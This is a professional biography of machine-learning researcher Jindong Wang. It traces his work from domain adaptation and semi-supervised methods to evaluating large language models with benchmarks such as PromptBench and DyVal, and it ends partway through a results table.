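# Jindong Wang: a professional biography, from transfer learning to the evaluation of large language models

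## Education and doctoral research on transfer learning, to 2019

Jindong Wang is a machine-learning researcher who became known for his work on transfer learning and later turned to testing large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. After finishing his doctorate in 2019, he worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing until 2024. Since January 2025 he has been an assistant professor of data science at William & Mary in Williamsburg, Virginia.

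### The problem behind the early work

Suppose a shop trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on photographs from its online catalogue. The photographs are sharp and evenly lit, and each shows one object against a white background. When customers use the program on their phones to identify a mug on a crowded kitchen table, it makes far more mistakes than it did on the catalogue. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Transfer Learning with Dynamic Distribution Adaptation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives nearly the same example, comparing online product images with images taken at home, and adds one from text, the difference between reviews of electronics and reviews of clothes.

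The shop could pay people to label thousands of phone snapshots, but that is slow and expensive, and it would have to start again for the next kind of picture. In transfer learning, researchers try to avoid this by using what a model learned on one task or dataset to improve performance on another. Wang did most of his doctoral work in a branch called domain adaptation, which uses labelled data from a "source domain" (here, the catalogue) to build a model for a different "target domain" (the snapshots), where the data is usually unlabelled.

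Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In domain adaptation, each question is a picture from the target domain. Researchers hide its label from the method, and the score is the percentage of pictures the method labels correctly. Office+Caltech10, a standard benchmark of the 2010s, has four collections of pictures showing the same ten kinds of object, including one collection from Amazon and one from a webcam. Training on one collection and testing on another gives twelve tasks.

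### Beijing and Hong Kong

Wang received a bachelor's degree in engineering from North China University of Technology in 2014 and a doctorate from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2019, according to his William & Mary profile, *Jindong Wang*. On his own homepage, also titled *Jindong Wang*, he lists the doctorate under the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These are the same degree, because ICT is one of the academy's research institutes and the university enrols the institutes' doctoral students and grants their degrees. Wang's papers from these years list both affiliations.

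Wang's closest collaborator at ICT was Yiqiang Chen, who belonged to the same mobile computing laboratory. Chen co-authored Wang's main doctoral paper and was the corresponding author of several others, as one would expect of a doctoral supervisor. He was very probably Wang's supervisor, but neither Wang's homepage nor his profiles at Microsoft and William & Mary list one.

Wang visited Qiang Yang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2018, from April to August according to an older version of Wang's homepage. Yang was already a central figure in transfer learning. He and Sinno Jialin Pan had written the 2010 survey that Wang's papers cite as the popular introduction to the field. Yang co-authored two of Wang's papers in 2019.

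Some of Wang's early papers concern wearable sensors. In *Deep Transfer Learning for Cross-domain Activity Recognition*, Wang and Chen (2018) consider a person with motion sensors on several parts of the body. The readings from the legs and torso are labelled as walking or running, but those from the arm are not. Training on every other body part can make the predictions for the arm worse, because some parts move quite differently. Their method therefore ranks the body parts by similarity to the target and trains a neural network only on data from the most similar ones. The ranking relied partly on their own judgement. If the target was the right hand, they would give the left hand a large weight and the torso a small one.

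*Stratified Transfer Learning for Cross-domain Activity Recognition* (2018) used the same three public datasets but transferred knowledge separately within each activity, whereas earlier methods had corrected for one overall shift between body parts. Wang's main method for images, published that October, uses both kinds of correction and is designed to estimate how much of each a problem needs.

### MEDA

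Wang, Feng and colleagues (2018) presented Manifold Embedded Distribution Alignment (MEDA) in *Visual Domain Adaptation with Manifold Embedded Distribution Alignment*. The method tries to reduce two mismatches between source and target. One is the overall mismatch, which the paper calls a difference in the marginal distribution. For example, phone snapshots are darker and more cluttered than catalogue photographs. There can also be a mismatch within each class, which the paper treats as a difference in the conditional distribution. The catalogue might show mugs from the side while customers photograph theirs from above, and chairs might look much the same in both.

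Earlier methods such as joint distribution adaptation (JDA), from 2013, reduced both mismatches but gave them equal weight. In 2017, Wang and Chen published a forerunner of MEDA that let the user set the weight, whereas MEDA estimates it from the data.

MEDA first changes how it represents the pictures. A computer describes a picture by a list of numbers, called features, and the same object can have quite different features in the two domains. MEDA summarises each domain by the main directions in which its features vary, and treats each summary as a point on a curved surface called a Grassmann manifold. It then draws a path between the two points and describes every picture from all the positions along that path, which makes pictures from the two domains easier to compare. Wang and his co-authors took this step from a 2012 method called the geodesic flow kernel.

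With the new features in hand, MEDA looks for the classifier f that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (yᵢ − f(zᵢ))² + η‖f‖² + λD + ρR

Here zᵢ is the new features of the i-th labelled source picture and yᵢ is its label, so the first term measures errors on the source data. The second term penalises needlessly complicated classifiers. D is the mismatch between the domains, and R penalises f for giving different answers to pictures that are close neighbours. The user chooses η, λ and ρ, which set the weights of the terms.

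D itself combines the two mismatches:

D = (1 − μ) · D(overall) + μ · [D(class 1) + D(class 2) + … + D(class C)]

Each D on the right is the squared distance between the average output of f on source pictures and its average output on target pictures, taken over all the pictures or over one class at a time. The weight μ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the overall mismatch counts, at 1 only the mismatches within classes count, and at 0.5 both count equally, as in the earlier methods.

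The class terms require the classes of the target pictures, but those pictures have no labels. MEDA therefore trains a simple classifier on the source data and uses its predictions on the target as provisional labels. It then solves for f, replaces the provisional labels with f's predictions, and repeats. The experiments used ten rounds.

MEDA estimates μ afresh in every round. It trains a second, very simple classifier to tell which domain a picture came from, and turns that classifier's error rate ε into a distance:

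d = 2(1 − 2ε)

If the domains are so alike that the classifier does no better than a coin toss, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it never errs, d is 2. MEDA computes this distance once for all the pictures together and once for each class, and then sets

μ = 1 − d(overall) / [d(overall) + d(class 1) + … + d(class C)]

In an invented example, mugs and chairs are the only classes. Over all pictures the classifier mistakes the domain 20% of the time, so d(overall) = 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2. The error is 10% for mugs alone, which gives 1.6, and 30% for chairs alone, which gives 0.8. Then μ = 1 − 1.2/(1.2 + 1.6 + 0.8), or about 0.67, so the mismatch within classes gets two thirds of the weight and the overall mismatch gets one third.

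The formula adds up the class distances instead of averaging them, so μ rises with the number of classes. If the distance were 1.2 both between the domains as a whole and for each of ten classes, μ would be 1 − 1.2/13.2, or about 0.91.

Wang and his co-authors tested MEDA on 28 tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for MEDA and four of the methods they compared it with. The support vector machine (SVM) is an ordinary classifier without adaptation. ARTL (adaptation regularization) learns the classifier and the alignment together, but using the original features. JGSA (joint geometrical and statistical alignment) was the strongest competitor overall.

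| Tasks | SVM | JDA | ARTL | JGSA | MEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office+Caltech10, hand-designed features (12 tasks) | 41.1 | 46.8 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Office+Caltech10, neural-network features (12 tasks) | 82.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Handwritten digits and everyday photographs (4 tasks) | 56.3 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 75.9 |

MEDA averaged 73.2% accuracy over all 28 tasks, against 69.7% for JGSA, which is a solid gain by the standards of the field. It came first on 21 of the tasks. Replacing hand-designed features with ones from a trained neural network raised the plain SVM's accuracy from 41.1% to 82.0% on the same pictures. This was a far larger gain than any adaptation method produced, though the paper does not dwell on it.

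It is less clear how much of MEDA's gain came from the estimated weight, its most novel part. The researchers also tried every value of the weight, μ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On one task, from the Caltech pictures to the Amazon ones, the estimate gave 56.5%, the same as the average over all those values, while the best value gave 57.0%. The estimate helped more on another task, from the photograph collection ImageNet to a second one, VOC2007, where it gave 67.3%, compared with an average of 63.7% and a best of 67.6%. The change of features had a larger effect on some tasks. From Caltech to the webcam pictures, it raised the average over all weights from 33.5% to 54.0%.

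Wang's 2019 journal article on dynamic distribution adaptation, co-written with Yang and others, generalised the weighting idea and also built it into a deep neural network. But *Easy Transfer Learning By Exploiting Intra-domain Structures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), also co-written with Yang, listed MEDA among the methods that were too much trouble to use. Users have to choose MEDA's settings, usually by trying several and checking the results against labelled data, but in domain adaptation there are no labelled data for the target. According to the earlier MEDA paper, the method's few parameters could be set from experience or by this same kind of checking.

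The replacement, EasyTL, has no settings to choose. It computes the average, or centre, of each class in the source data, then assigns the target pictures to classes so that their total distance from the centres is as small as possible and no class is empty. An optional first step adjusts the source features so that their spread matches that of the target features. Within a year, EasyTL had beaten the more elaborate MEDA on Office-Home, a benchmark with 65 kinds of object, by 63.3% to 60.3%. It also suited the small devices that Wang and Chen had been working with from the start.

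### FedHealth and the doctoral awards

In July 2019, Wang and his co-authors described FedHealth, a system that was also designed for wearables. It relies on federated learning, a way to train a shared model without collecting the data in one place. Each phone or wristband improves a copy of the model using its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them with those from other devices. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, trace the framework to Google in 2016. They offer it as an answer to two problems: demands for privacy are getting stricter, and most industries' data sit in "isolated islands". The FedHealth paper uses the same phrase to describe health data. Both problems are acute there because records of people's sleep and movement are sensitive, and the companies that hold them cannot simply pool them.

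A model trained by federated learning across thousands of people fits the group, but any one person may walk or sleep quite differently. Each user is in effect a small target domain, a problem Wang knew well from his other work. FedHealth therefore uses federated learning to train a shared model, then transfer learning to adapt it to each user. Yang and colleagues had already set out "federated transfer learning" as a category, and FedHealth's creators described it as the first such system for wearable healthcare. In tests on recognising activities from wearable sensors, they found that it gave accurate, personalised results while keeping the data private. A later journal version also reports an application that helps diagnose Parkinson's disease.

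Wang's homepage lists a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Crowd Science and Engineering, where he presented the work on choosing between body parts, and another at a 2019 workshop on federated learning. Microsoft's profile of him identifies the second as the best application paper award, given to FedHealth. Both pages also mention a prize for his doctoral thesis that goes to only one ICT student a year. The older version of his homepage calls it the excellent thesis award of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and both descriptions can be true if the academy honours one thesis from ICT each year. Microsoft's wording is so close to Wang's that he probably supplied it. William & Mary's profile omits the thesis prize and mentions best paper awards from "several international conferences and workshops" without naming them. The details of all three awards therefore rest on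 Wang's own word, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

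## A repository, a textbook and the first years at Microsoft Research Asia

In April 2017, while still a doctoral student, Wang started "transferlearning", a public collection of material on transfer learning hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. It probably reached more people than any of his early papers. He followed it with a free handbook and then a textbook in two languages.

### The transferlearning repository

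Wang created the repository, a public folder of files on GitHub, on 30 April 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It consists mostly of links with short notes in a mixture of Chinese and English. In spring 2024 its front page had numbered sections for new papers, tutorials, research areas, theory and surveys, code, scholars, theses, datasets and competitions. Wang filed the papers by topic and by date, and often added a line on what a paper was about. He also collected published scores alongside the datasets, so a researcher with a new method could look up the results to beat.

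The code includes two toolboxes that put many methods into a common framework. DeepDA covers domain adaptation, and DeepDG covers domain generalization, which means training a model for domains from which researchers have no data at all. Beginners could use slides, videos and a column on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, with a title that means roughly "Little Wang Loves Transfer". In *Everything about Transfer Learning*, an older version of the front page, Wang described the collection as "Probably the most complete repository?" and asked readers to contribute.

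GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation. Ecosyste.ms counted 12,488 stars for transferlearning on 17 January 2024, and SourcePulse's *transferlearning by jindongwang* listed 14,333 in late May 2026. Wang's older homepage, from January 2024, gives a total of over 16,000 stars for six projects, roughly three quarters of them for transferlearning. The repository's growth has slowed from about 155 stars a month up to January 2024 to only 20 in the month before SourcePulse's count. By then, nobody had changed its files for about a year.

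### From handbook to textbook

Wang (2018) also wrote *Transfer Learning Tutorial* (迁移学习简明手册, "Concise Handbook of Transfer Learning"), a free introduction in Chinese that gave newcomers more guidance than a list of links. He put its source files in a separate GitHub repository and invited readers to report mistakes. The repository had about 2,500 stars by April 2026, according to SrcLog's *transferlearning-tutorial*.

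In 2021 Wang and Yiqiang Chen, his main collaborator from his doctoral years, published a Chinese textbook, 迁移学习导论 ("Introduction to Transfer Learning"). Springer and the Publishing House of Electronics Industry in Beijing jointly published the 329-page English version, *Introduction to Transfer Learning: Algorithms and Practice* (Wang and Chen, 2023), at the end of March 2023. Wang no longer maintains the handbook but has left it online with a note that it is "significantly different from the book".

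The textbook is organised around when to transfer, where to transfer and how to transfer. After an introduction to machine learning, Wang and Chen set out a general framework from which they derive most existing methods. They then cover three groups of older methods in turn, which give more weight to source examples that resemble the target, match the statistics of the two domains, and match their geometry. MEDA, Wang's main doctoral method, combines the last two. The first part ends with theory and the practical problem of choosing settings, which had led Wang from MEDA to EasyTL.

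The second part, on modern methods, opens with pretraining and fine-tuning, which means training a network on a large general dataset and then on a smaller one for the task at hand. Wang and Chen treat it as the foundation for the deep-learning chapters that follow. Later chapters cover domain generalization, safety, changing environments and learning with few labels. The third part is worked code for images, text, speech, activity recognition and federated healthcare. The last two topics come straight from Wang's doctoral research. The book therefore mainly adds explanation and a fixed order of study to the repository, with programs written for the chapters.

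### Microsoft Research Asia and DSAN

Wang joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2019. The author biographies in Wang and Chen's English textbook list him as a senior researcher there. He had been the first author of most of his main doctoral papers, but other people, several of them students or interns, led the best-known papers of his early Microsoft years, often with Wang as a corresponding author.

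The work closest to his doctorate was the Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network (DSAN). Yongchun Zhu and Fuzhen Zhuang of ICT, Wang's old institute, led the project, with Wang's Microsoft colleagues Guolin Ke and Jiang Bian among the co-authors. *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification* (2021) describes a neural network trained to classify the source pictures while reducing the mismatch between the domains within each class. MEDA had balanced that mismatch against the overall mismatch between the domains. DSAN has no separate term for the overall mismatch, because if the classes match, the domains as a whole should roughly match too, provided each class is about equally common in both.

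DSAN also gives uncertain labels less weight than MEDA does. If the network rates a target picture as 70% likely to be a mug and 30% likely to be a bowl, the picture counts towards the averages of both classes in those proportions, so a wrong guess distorts the averages less.

The strongest competing methods used adversarial training, in which one network learns to tell the domains apart while another learns to fool it. DSAN did not use it and trained faster. On Office-Home it reached 67.6%, compared with 65.8% for the best adversarial method in the comparison and 63.3% for EasyTL in 2019. Zhu and colleagues claimed gains of more than 3% on four benchmarks, but their tables show smaller leads over the strongest competitor on three of them: 1.8 points on Office-Home, 2.5 on ImageCLEF-DA and at most 2.8 on Adaptiope. In 2025, *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms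 for Image Classification* still credited DSAN's way of measuring mismatch with the best recent results among methods of its type.

### FlexMatch

Wang's other main subject in these years was semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The two sets usually come from the same source, so there need not be a shift between domains. The central technique, which MEDA had also used, is to treat the model's own predictions as provisional labels, called pseudo-labels.

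FixMatch, a method that Google researchers published in 2020, shows how this works. The model first assigns a probability to each class for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled picture, perhaps flipped or slightly cropped. If the highest probability is above 0.95, FixMatch takes that class as the pseudo-label and trains the model to predict it from a heavily distorted copy of the same picture. Otherwise, FixMatch skips the picture for the time being.

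The fixed threshold keeps out many wrong labels, but it favours classes that are easy to learn. The model soon becomes confident about those and gets thousands of extra examples of them. It is rarely confident about hard classes, so it gets few extra examples of the classes it most needs to learn. In *FlexMatch*, Bowen Zhang, Yidong Wang and colleagues (2021) found that FixMatch reached only 56.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after 200,000 training steps, because the model had still not learned half of the classes properly.

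Their remedy was to give each class its own threshold and lower it for the classes the model was struggling with. The ideal guide would be the model's accuracy on each class, but measuring that takes labelled pictures, which are scarce. FlexMatch instead counts how many unlabelled pictures the model has assigned to each class with a confidence above 0.95. It divides each count by the largest one to get a score β between 0 and 1, and then sets

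threshold = 0.95 × β / (2 − β)

In an invented example, a model is training on 1,000 unlabelled pictures, half of mugs and half of bowls, and has confidently labelled 450 as mugs and 360 as bowls. For mugs β is 1, so the threshold stays at 0.95. For bowls β is 360/450 = 0.8, so the threshold falls to 0.95 × 0.8/1.2, or about 0.63. The model now trains on a picture it rates as 70% likely to be a bowl, which FixMatch would have ignored, but still leaves out one it rates as 70% likely to be a mug. As the model gets better at recognising bowls, their threshold rises, reaching 0.78 at 405 confident labels and returning to 0.95 if the two counts become equal.

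The counts are unreliable at the very start of training, when the model may put nearly everything into one class. FlexMatch therefore divides by the number of unused pictures instead, as long as they outnumber those in the largest class. This makes all thresholds start near zero and rise gradually.

The table gives error rates in per cent, so lower is better. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and SVHN contains images of digits from house numbers. STL-10 has ten classes, but its unlabelled pictures include other kinds of object. FreeMatch is the successor to FlexMatch.

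| Dataset | Labelled pictures | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 7.47 | 4.97 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 4.21 | 4.19 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 46.42 | 39.94 | 37.98 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 35.97 | 29.15 | 15.56 |
| SVHN | 40 | 3.81 | 8.19 | 1.97 |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 43.66 | 41.85 | 40.57 |

Zhang and colleagues reported that FlexMatch cut errors by 13.96% on CIFAR-100 and 18.96% on STL-10 with four labels per class. These relative reductions correspond to 6.5 and 6.8 percentage points, which is still a lot for a change that adds almost no computation. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the advantage almost disappeared. On CIFAR-100, FlexMatch matched FixMatch's final accuracy in less than a fifth of the training time.

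Except on ImageNet, the figures are the lowest error at any saved point in training, which makes every method look better. Zhang and colleagues also reported the median error over the last 20 saved points, and on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels FlexMatch still had the lower error, at 5.19% against 7.99%.

On SVHN, FlexMatch did much worse than FixMatch. The researchers said this was because some digits are rarer than others, and FlexMatch treats a rare class as a hard one. Suppose the invented example had 800 mugs and 200 bowls, and the model had confidently recognised every one. β for bowls would be only 0.25 and their threshold 0.14, so any picture that the model leaned even slightly towards labelling a bowl would pass. FixMatch's fixed threshold doesn't cause this problem on an easy task like reading digits.

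Zhang and Yidong Wang, both at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, contributed equally to FlexMatch. Jindong Wang was a corresponding author, as were Manabu Okumura and Takahiro Shinozaki of the Tokyo Institute of Technology. The other co-authors were Wenxin Hou of Microsoft and Hao Wu.

### FreeMatch and the shared code

Yidong Wang later interned at Microsoft Research Asia, where he led FreeMatch with Hao Chen of Carnegie Mellon University. The co-authors included Jindong Wang and Xing Xie, a Microsoft colleague who later worked with Jindong Wang on language models. FlexMatch had still derived its thresholds from a fixed value of 0.95. *FreeMatch* (Yidong Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaced that value with a running average of the model's confidence on unlabelled pictures, which starts low and rises as the model learns. It scaled this average for each class and added a term that discourages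 the model from neglecting classes.

FreeMatch's headline gains over FlexMatch are in percentage points, unlike those in the FlexMatch paper, so the drop of 13.59 on STL-10 means that FreeMatch nearly halved the error. On CIFAR-10 with one label per class, the error fell from 13.85% to 8.07%. The new thresholds alone brought it to 10.37%, and the added term accounted for the rest of the drop. The size of this gain is uncertain, however, because FlexMatch's results there had a spread of about 12 points over three runs. FreeMatch also corrected the failure on SVHN, but for that dataset the researchers kept its thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95, which is very close to using FixMatch's fixed threshold.

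Comparisons like these are fair only if everything except the idea under test is the same. The FlexMatch team therefore released TorchSSL, a code library with nine semi-supervised methods, including their own, so that researchers could run them all under the same conditions. TorchSSL covered only images and trained every network from scratch. Testing FixMatch on the library's five datasets took the equivalent of 335 days on a single graphics processor, which few university groups could afford.

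*USB* (Yidong Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a library of 14 methods and 15 tasks, five each from images, text and audio. Yue Fan of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics shared lead authorship with Yidong Wang and Chen, and Jindong Wang was a corresponding author with Yue Zhang of Westlake University. Testing FixMatch on all 15 tasks took 39 GPU-days. A single run on CIFAR-100 took 11 hours, compared with 300 in TorchSSL. The saving came largely from starting with pretrained networks, and these figures exclude the time needed to pretrain them.

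The USB tests also showed that unlabelled data do not always help. With 20 labelled pictures from STL-10, a network that ignored the unlabelled ones had an error rate of 47.0%, while an older semi-supervised method called VAT had one of 52.0%. Most practitioners now start from a large pretrained model and adapt it with few labels or none, so semi-supervised and domain adaptation methods have become more specialised tools. Researchers still build on them. For example, *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) includes FreeMatch's formulas in full.

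## The move to evaluating large language models, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Wang was still publishing on semi-supervised learning, but a year later his main subject was testing large language models (LLMs). He explained the change after moving to William & Mary, in an undated statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI.

### Wang's own account

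Wang writes there that, as a machine-learning researcher, "I thought I understand the current AI models. However, I was wrong". He found it extremely hard to know why LLMs generalise to new material and why they sometimes fail to. He says researchers could offer some interpretation of what earlier kinds of machine-learning models were doing. He therefore shifted his focus to understanding and evaluating AI. He also argues that people should better understand and control the risks of AI "before applying it to everyone".

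Wang was answering a set question, "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" Existential safety concerns the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Although the question gave him reason to stress risk, he wrote only of "potential risks and pitfalls" and did not describe a catastrophe.

The statement belongs to his entry in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, which lists him under "Faculty members". The heading covers professors at universities around the world who have joined the network, not people with posts at the institute. Professors can apply if they want funding for graduate students or postdocs working on existential safety. Other researchers can apply for travel support, invitations to workshops and a place to present their work. The list also includes José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València,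 almost certainly the "Jose" whom Wang mentions as a long-standing collaborator and with whom he later wrote a paper on general scales for AI evaluation.

### From GLUE-X to ChatGPT

Wang's papers show a more gradual change than his statement does. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, he co-authored *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that applied his earlier work on distribution shift to language models. *GLUE-X* uses eight tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark for understanding English. Each model was trained on the usual data for a task, then tested on data from other sources. For instance, a model that had learned to tell positive from negative film reviews had to do the same with reviews from Amazon, Yelp and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution (OOD) because they differ in kind from the training data.

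GLUE-X compared 21 models on 15 out-of-distribution datasets. The best, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2% on the ordinary GLUE tests and 74.6% on GLUE-X, where people scored 81.3%. On average, the models' scores fell by about a fifth. Several models had already outscored people on GLUE, so the ordinary tests had overstated their ability.

This design works only if researchers know what a model was trained on. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, which might well have included all of GLUE. The presence of test questions in training data, known as "data contamination", inflates scores because the model may have memorized the answers.

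Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tried to avoid data ChatGPT had already seen by choosing out-of-distribution datasets released in 2022, since its training text reportedly ended in 2021. They admitted that similar reviews and medical cases could still have been in the training text. They also tested every model without further training, arguing that the largest models were becoming too expensive for most researchers to train or even load. Domain adaptation researchers could no longer run their usual experiments on the leading models, but could still ask them questions. This limit probably helped push Wang towards evaluation, although his statement does not mention it.

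The study appeared in February 2023. OpenAI did not yet offer an API for ChatGPT, which kept the test small. Hao Chen of Carnegie Mellon University ran the questions on the 13 February version of ChatGPT. The datasets add up to 2,237 examples, though the paper's text gives 2,089.

Most of the examples were adversarial texts, which are written or altered to make a model go wrong, for instance by adding typing errors or distracting phrases. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate of the ten models on all six adversarial classification datasets. Its error rate ranged from 18.0% on spotting duplicate questions to 55.3% on ANLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On ANLI, the next best OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had an error rate of 62.9%, and random guessing would give 66.7%.

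ChatGPT's advantage on out-of-distribution (OOD) data was much smaller. The researchers used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms; higher scores are better. On 331 Flipkart reviews, ChatGPT scored 60.6, the same as DeBERTa-L, a model about 400 times smaller. On 100 medical cases, each with 50 possible diagnoses, it scored 20.2 against 19.6 for text-davinci-003, a difference that means very little with so few cases. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was better than its competitors but "far from perfection", and the evidence supports the second claim more strongly than the first.

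### Adversarial prompts and PromptBench

The ChatGPT study had used altered texts. Wang's next large study, in June 2023, altered the prompt, which is the model's instructions for handling a text. A company might use one prompt to sort thousands of customer reviews, so a badly worded prompt can spoil all the answers. The researchers called their test PromptBench and later renamed it PromptRobust.

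In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) define adversarial prompts broadly to include both deliberate attacks and ordinary mistakes. They altered prompts at four levels. For three of these, they used two methods of introducing typing errors, two methods of substituting synonyms, and two kinds of added text. The table gives the average drop in performance across all models and datasets.

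| Level | Alteration | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Typing errors | 17% and 21% |
| Word | Synonyms or similar words | 31% and 33% |
| Sentence | Irrelevant text at the end, such as "and true is true" | 11% and 12% |
| Meaning | Prompts written in six other languages, then translated into English | 22% |

The drop is relative to the model's score with the original prompt:

drop = 1 − (score with altered prompt / score with original prompt)

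Suppose a model sorts 80% of reviews correctly with the original prompt and 60% after someone replaces a few of the prompt's words with synonyms. The relative drop in accuracy is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. A weaker model that falls from 40% to 30% has the same relative drop, although it loses 10 percentage points rather than 20.

The tests used 13 datasets covering eight tasks, including judging sentiment, translation and mathematics. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers took three prompts of each of four types and altered each prompt with seven methods, producing 84 adversarial prompts. They did this for 57 combinations, for a total of 4,788 prompts.

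Replacing words with synonyms lowered performance the most. The drop is given as 39% in the paper's introduction, but as 33% in its results for the more harmful of the two methods. A spelling checker can easily catch typing errors, but it would miss a synonym because the sentence is still correct English.

The losses behind these averages varied widely between models. Vicuna, a small open model, lost 69% of its performance and Llama 2 lost 51%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is probably too low. Attacking the model directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with prompts they had made to mislead ChatGPT, and they found that such prompts often lose their effect on a different model.

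For ordinary users, the measured drops in performance are closer to a bad case than a typical one. The methods for typing errors and synonyms search for changes that make the model fail, and making one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through a dataset on average. A person who mistypes a word at random will usually do less harm. Still, people might make these changes, since at least 85% of human readers in a check found the altered prompts acceptable. Adding three solved examples to a prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%.

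PromptBench is now the name of a software library that Wang and his colleagues released in December 2023. *PromptBench* (2023) provides tools for loading models and datasets, trying different prompts, running the adversarial attacks and generating new test questions. Other researchers can use the library to run their own experiments beyond those in the earlier study.

### The survey and the collaborators

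In the summer of 2023 Wang also helped to write *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a guide to this fast-growing field organised around three questions. "What to evaluate" covers tasks ranging from language and reasoning to ethics, medicine and education. "Where to evaluate" covers the choice of datasets and benchmarks, and "how to evaluate" covers the procedure, such as whether people or programs judge the answers. Chang, Wang and colleagues called it the first comprehensive survey on evaluating LLMs, and they kept an online list of new work alongside it. A journal of the Association for Computing Machinery accepted the survey.

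A small table in the survey supports Wang's later account of his change of direction. It rates interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's workings, as "Good" for traditional machine learning, "Poor" for deep learning and "Poorer" for LLMs. Wang co-authored the survey in 2023, well before he wrote to the Future of Life Institute.

Yupeng Chang and Xu Wang of Jilin University led the survey, and Jindong Wang was a corresponding author with Yuan Wu, also of Jilin. This was Jindong Wang's usual role in his main LLM papers from these years, and he was first author only of the ChatGPT study.

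Xing Xie, Wang's senior colleague at Microsoft Research Asia, co-authored all of these papers and was usually listed last, as senior researchers in computer science often are. Kaijie Zhu, an intern from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was first author of the PromptBench study and joint first author of the paper on the library.

Several of the others had worked with Wang before. Hao Chen, who had helped lead FreeMatch and USB, worked on the ChatGPT tests, PromptBench and the survey. So did Linyi Yang of Westlake University, who had led GLUE-X with Shuibai Zhang. Yidong Wang, who had helped lead FlexMatch, had moved to Peking University, where he led PandaLM, a model trained to compare two LLMs' answers and pick the better one. According to *Papers*, the group's online publication list, a version of PandaLM reached 88% of GPT-4's ability at this task, measured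 against human judgements.

### DyVal

Choosing recent datasets, as Wang had done for ChatGPT, helps only until the next model is trained. A more lasting remedy is dynamic evaluation, in which a program generates new questions for each test. Zhu and Jiaao Chen of Georgia Tech led the group's main attempt, DyVal, with Wang as corresponding author. Wang later cited it to the Future of Life Institute as his example of research related to existential safety. *DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had presented it more modestly, as an answer to data contamination and to benchmarks of fixed difficulty.

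DyVal builds each problem from a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. In an arithmetic problem, the program works backwards from the final result. It first chooses the operations at random and then draws random starting numbers for them to combine. One example from the paper amounts to this:

- aaa = 9, aab = 3 and aad = 4
- aac = aaa + aab
- aae = √aad
- aaf = aac − aae

The program writes these relations as English sentences and adds a question about the value of aaf. The model has to work out that aac is 12 and aae is 2, so aaf is 10. Because the program built the problem, the correct answer is already known and nobody has to mark the test by hand. The meaningless names prevent the model from guessing the answer from the setting, as it might in a story about apples.

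The researchers can make a problem harder by adding layers to the graph, which adds reasoning steps, or by letting each step combine more values. They can also add irrelevant sentences or describe the steps out of order. Extra layers caused the most trouble in their tests on ChatGPT.

Larger graphs also give better protection against memorised answers. If there are k possible operations and n possible starting numbers, a graph with a operations and b starting numbers gives

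kᵃ × nᵇ

different problems. Zhu and colleagues give an example with six operations and ten numbers. The hardest arithmetic level has seven operations and eight starting numbers, so there are 6⁷ × 10⁸, or about 28 trillion, possible problems. The easiest level has one operation and two numbers, which gives only 6 × 10² = 600. A test of 500 questions would almost certainly repeat some of them. This matters little in practice, since a model hardly needs to memorise sums as simple as 3 + 9.

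The next table shows accuracy in per cent on the easiest and hardest levels, with the steps described in the order needed to solve them. The researchers used the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The last task is to determine whether a path of arrows leads from one point in a network to another.

| Task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
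| Arithmetic | 98.0 → 79.3 | 95.0 → 72.4 | 12.3 → 2.8 |
| Linear equations | 56.3 → 38.8 | 36.2 → 13.8 | 0 → 0 |
| True/false logic | 100 → 96.0 | 99.8 → 99.4 | 25.3 → 10.9 |
| Deduction | 100 → 96.2 | 81.9 → 56.4 | 45.4 → 20.6 |
| Finding a route | 83.7 → 63.0 | 59.5 → 49.4 | 21.6 → 33.7 |

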